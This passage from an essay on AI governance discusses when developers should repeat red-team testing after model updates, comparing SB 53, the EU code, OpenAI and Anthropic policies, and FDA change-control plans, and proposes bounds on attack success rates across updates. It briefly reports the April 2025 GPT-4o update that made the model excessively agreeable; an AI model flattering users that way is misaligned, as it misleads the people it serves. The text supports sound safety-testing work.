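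Not all of these triggers require new attacks on the model. Under SB 53, a large developer has to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, but the law doesn't prescribe a particular red-team test. Each developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides whether a change is substantial, so two developers could make the same change, such as replacing a safety filter, and differ on whether they have to publish a new report.

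The EU code is more specific about updates. A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the earlier case for its safety has to complete a new assessment before releasing the change. The code also calls for lighter tests during development, at points the developer can define by time, computing power or stage of training.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements, and whether it covers a model depends on specific amounts of computing power. The company's own policy, the Preparedness Framework, doesn't depend on those amounts, so it could require an assessment of a smaller model that falls outside the legal rules.

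Capability triggers can lead to quick action. In August 2026, OpenAI's internal tests suggested that Astra might reach the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused internal work on the model until it met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Since then, OpenAI has also described triggers based on who can use a model. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company evaluates both the model and its safeguards during research, before employees use the model for practical work, and before public release. A model must pass a safety review to reach the next stage.

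Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment of a model that was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, or six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and related techniques. Claude Opus 4.1 was a small upgrade that met neither criterion. Anthropic still tested it, including for harmful requests, prompt injection and malicious coding, and published the results in its *System Card Addendum* (2025).

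A model can also become easier to attack without becoming more capable. The update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable in April 2025 harmed its behaviour, but checking only for gains in dangerous abilities would probably have missed it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't extend the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This helps determine whether new dangers have appeared, but doesn't show whether Opus 4.8 resists jailbreaks as well as its predecessor did. Changes to refusals, filters and tools therefore need to trigger red teaming, as well as gains in capability.

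### Fixed dates or every change?

Fixed dates are easy to plan for and enforce, but they can leave an outdated result in force for months. Suppose a model changes at random times, on average λ times a year. The average share of the year that passes before the first change is

(1 − e^(−λ)) / λ.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues estimated that commercial endpoints change 0.86 times a year. At that rate, a new result would describe the current model for about two thirds of the following year on average. At 12 changes a year, it would do so for only about a month. An annual audit may therefore be reasonable for a hiring tool that rarely changes, but not for a chatbot whose safeguards the developer updates every few weeks.

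Retesting after every change has drawbacks too. If a full red-team evaluation takes three weeks and must finish before release, a fix for a known jailbreak will reach users three weeks late. A developer that updates its filters every day, as in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, would always have the next version ready before it finished testing the current one. Developers might also avoid repeated tests by combining many small changes into one large update, which would make the cause of any new fault harder to find.

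Most developers will need tests of different depths. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes OpenAI's plan to use automated tests that can keep up with frequent updates, supplemented by more detailed reviews. A developer could release an urgent fix after a short automated test, then have human red-teamers examine it by an agreed deadline. Testers would still need a rule for deciding which changes are too large for the short test.

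### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a rule of this kind for medical devices that use AI. Normally, a manufacturer has to resubmit a device for review if it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan". The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one.

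In guidance completed in December 2024, the FDA asks for three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes, specific enough for the FDA to review them.
2. A protocol for making and testing each change, including the data, the retraining method, the performance the device must reach and the way the update will reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and together.

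For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a tumour-detection device on scans from new types of machine. It would state in advance how many scans it will use for testing and how accurate the device must be. The manufacturer could release the retrained device under the plan only if it meets that standard. The plan wouldn't cover changing the device to diagnose a different disease.

The law also prevents a series of small updates from lowering the standard. A manufacturer that uses an existing device as the benchmark for approving another must use the version the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan. Red teams face a similar problem. Suppose a developer accepts any update that raises the attack success rate by no more than 2 percentage points over the previous version. Ten updates that each add 1 point would all pass, and the attack success rate would rise by 10 points. If the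 developer compared each update with the last fully tested version, the third would fail.

The EU's AI Act contains a similar idea for high-risk systems that keep learning after release, although these rules don't apply yet. A substantial modification will require a new conformity assessment, but changes the provider specified in the original assessment won't count as substantial.

A developer and its outside testers could write such a plan for a language model. It might allow the developer to retrain an input filter as long as the model, system prompt and tools stay the same. After each retraining, the developer would run a set of old attacks and harmless requests. Human attackers would then spend a fixed number of hours looking for new attacks. The plan would limit how far the attack success rate could rise above that of the last fully tested version. Giving the model access to email would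 fall outside the plan and require a full retest.

The search for new attacks is essential because a language model's attackers adapt. A fixed set of attacks therefore goes out of date much sooner than a fixed set of scans, which can remain a fair test for some time because tumours don't change their appearance to get past the latest software. The necessary changes are also harder to list in advance, since nobody knows what the next jailbreak will look like. The plan could still name the components that the developer may change in an emergency and set a deadline for testing the repair.

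The FDA has to approve a plan before a manufacturer can use it. A private agreement between an AI developer and its testers would lack a regulator's authority, so the developer could drop it when a release was urgent. Publishing the agreement before testing begins would at least let outsiders see whether the developer had followed it.
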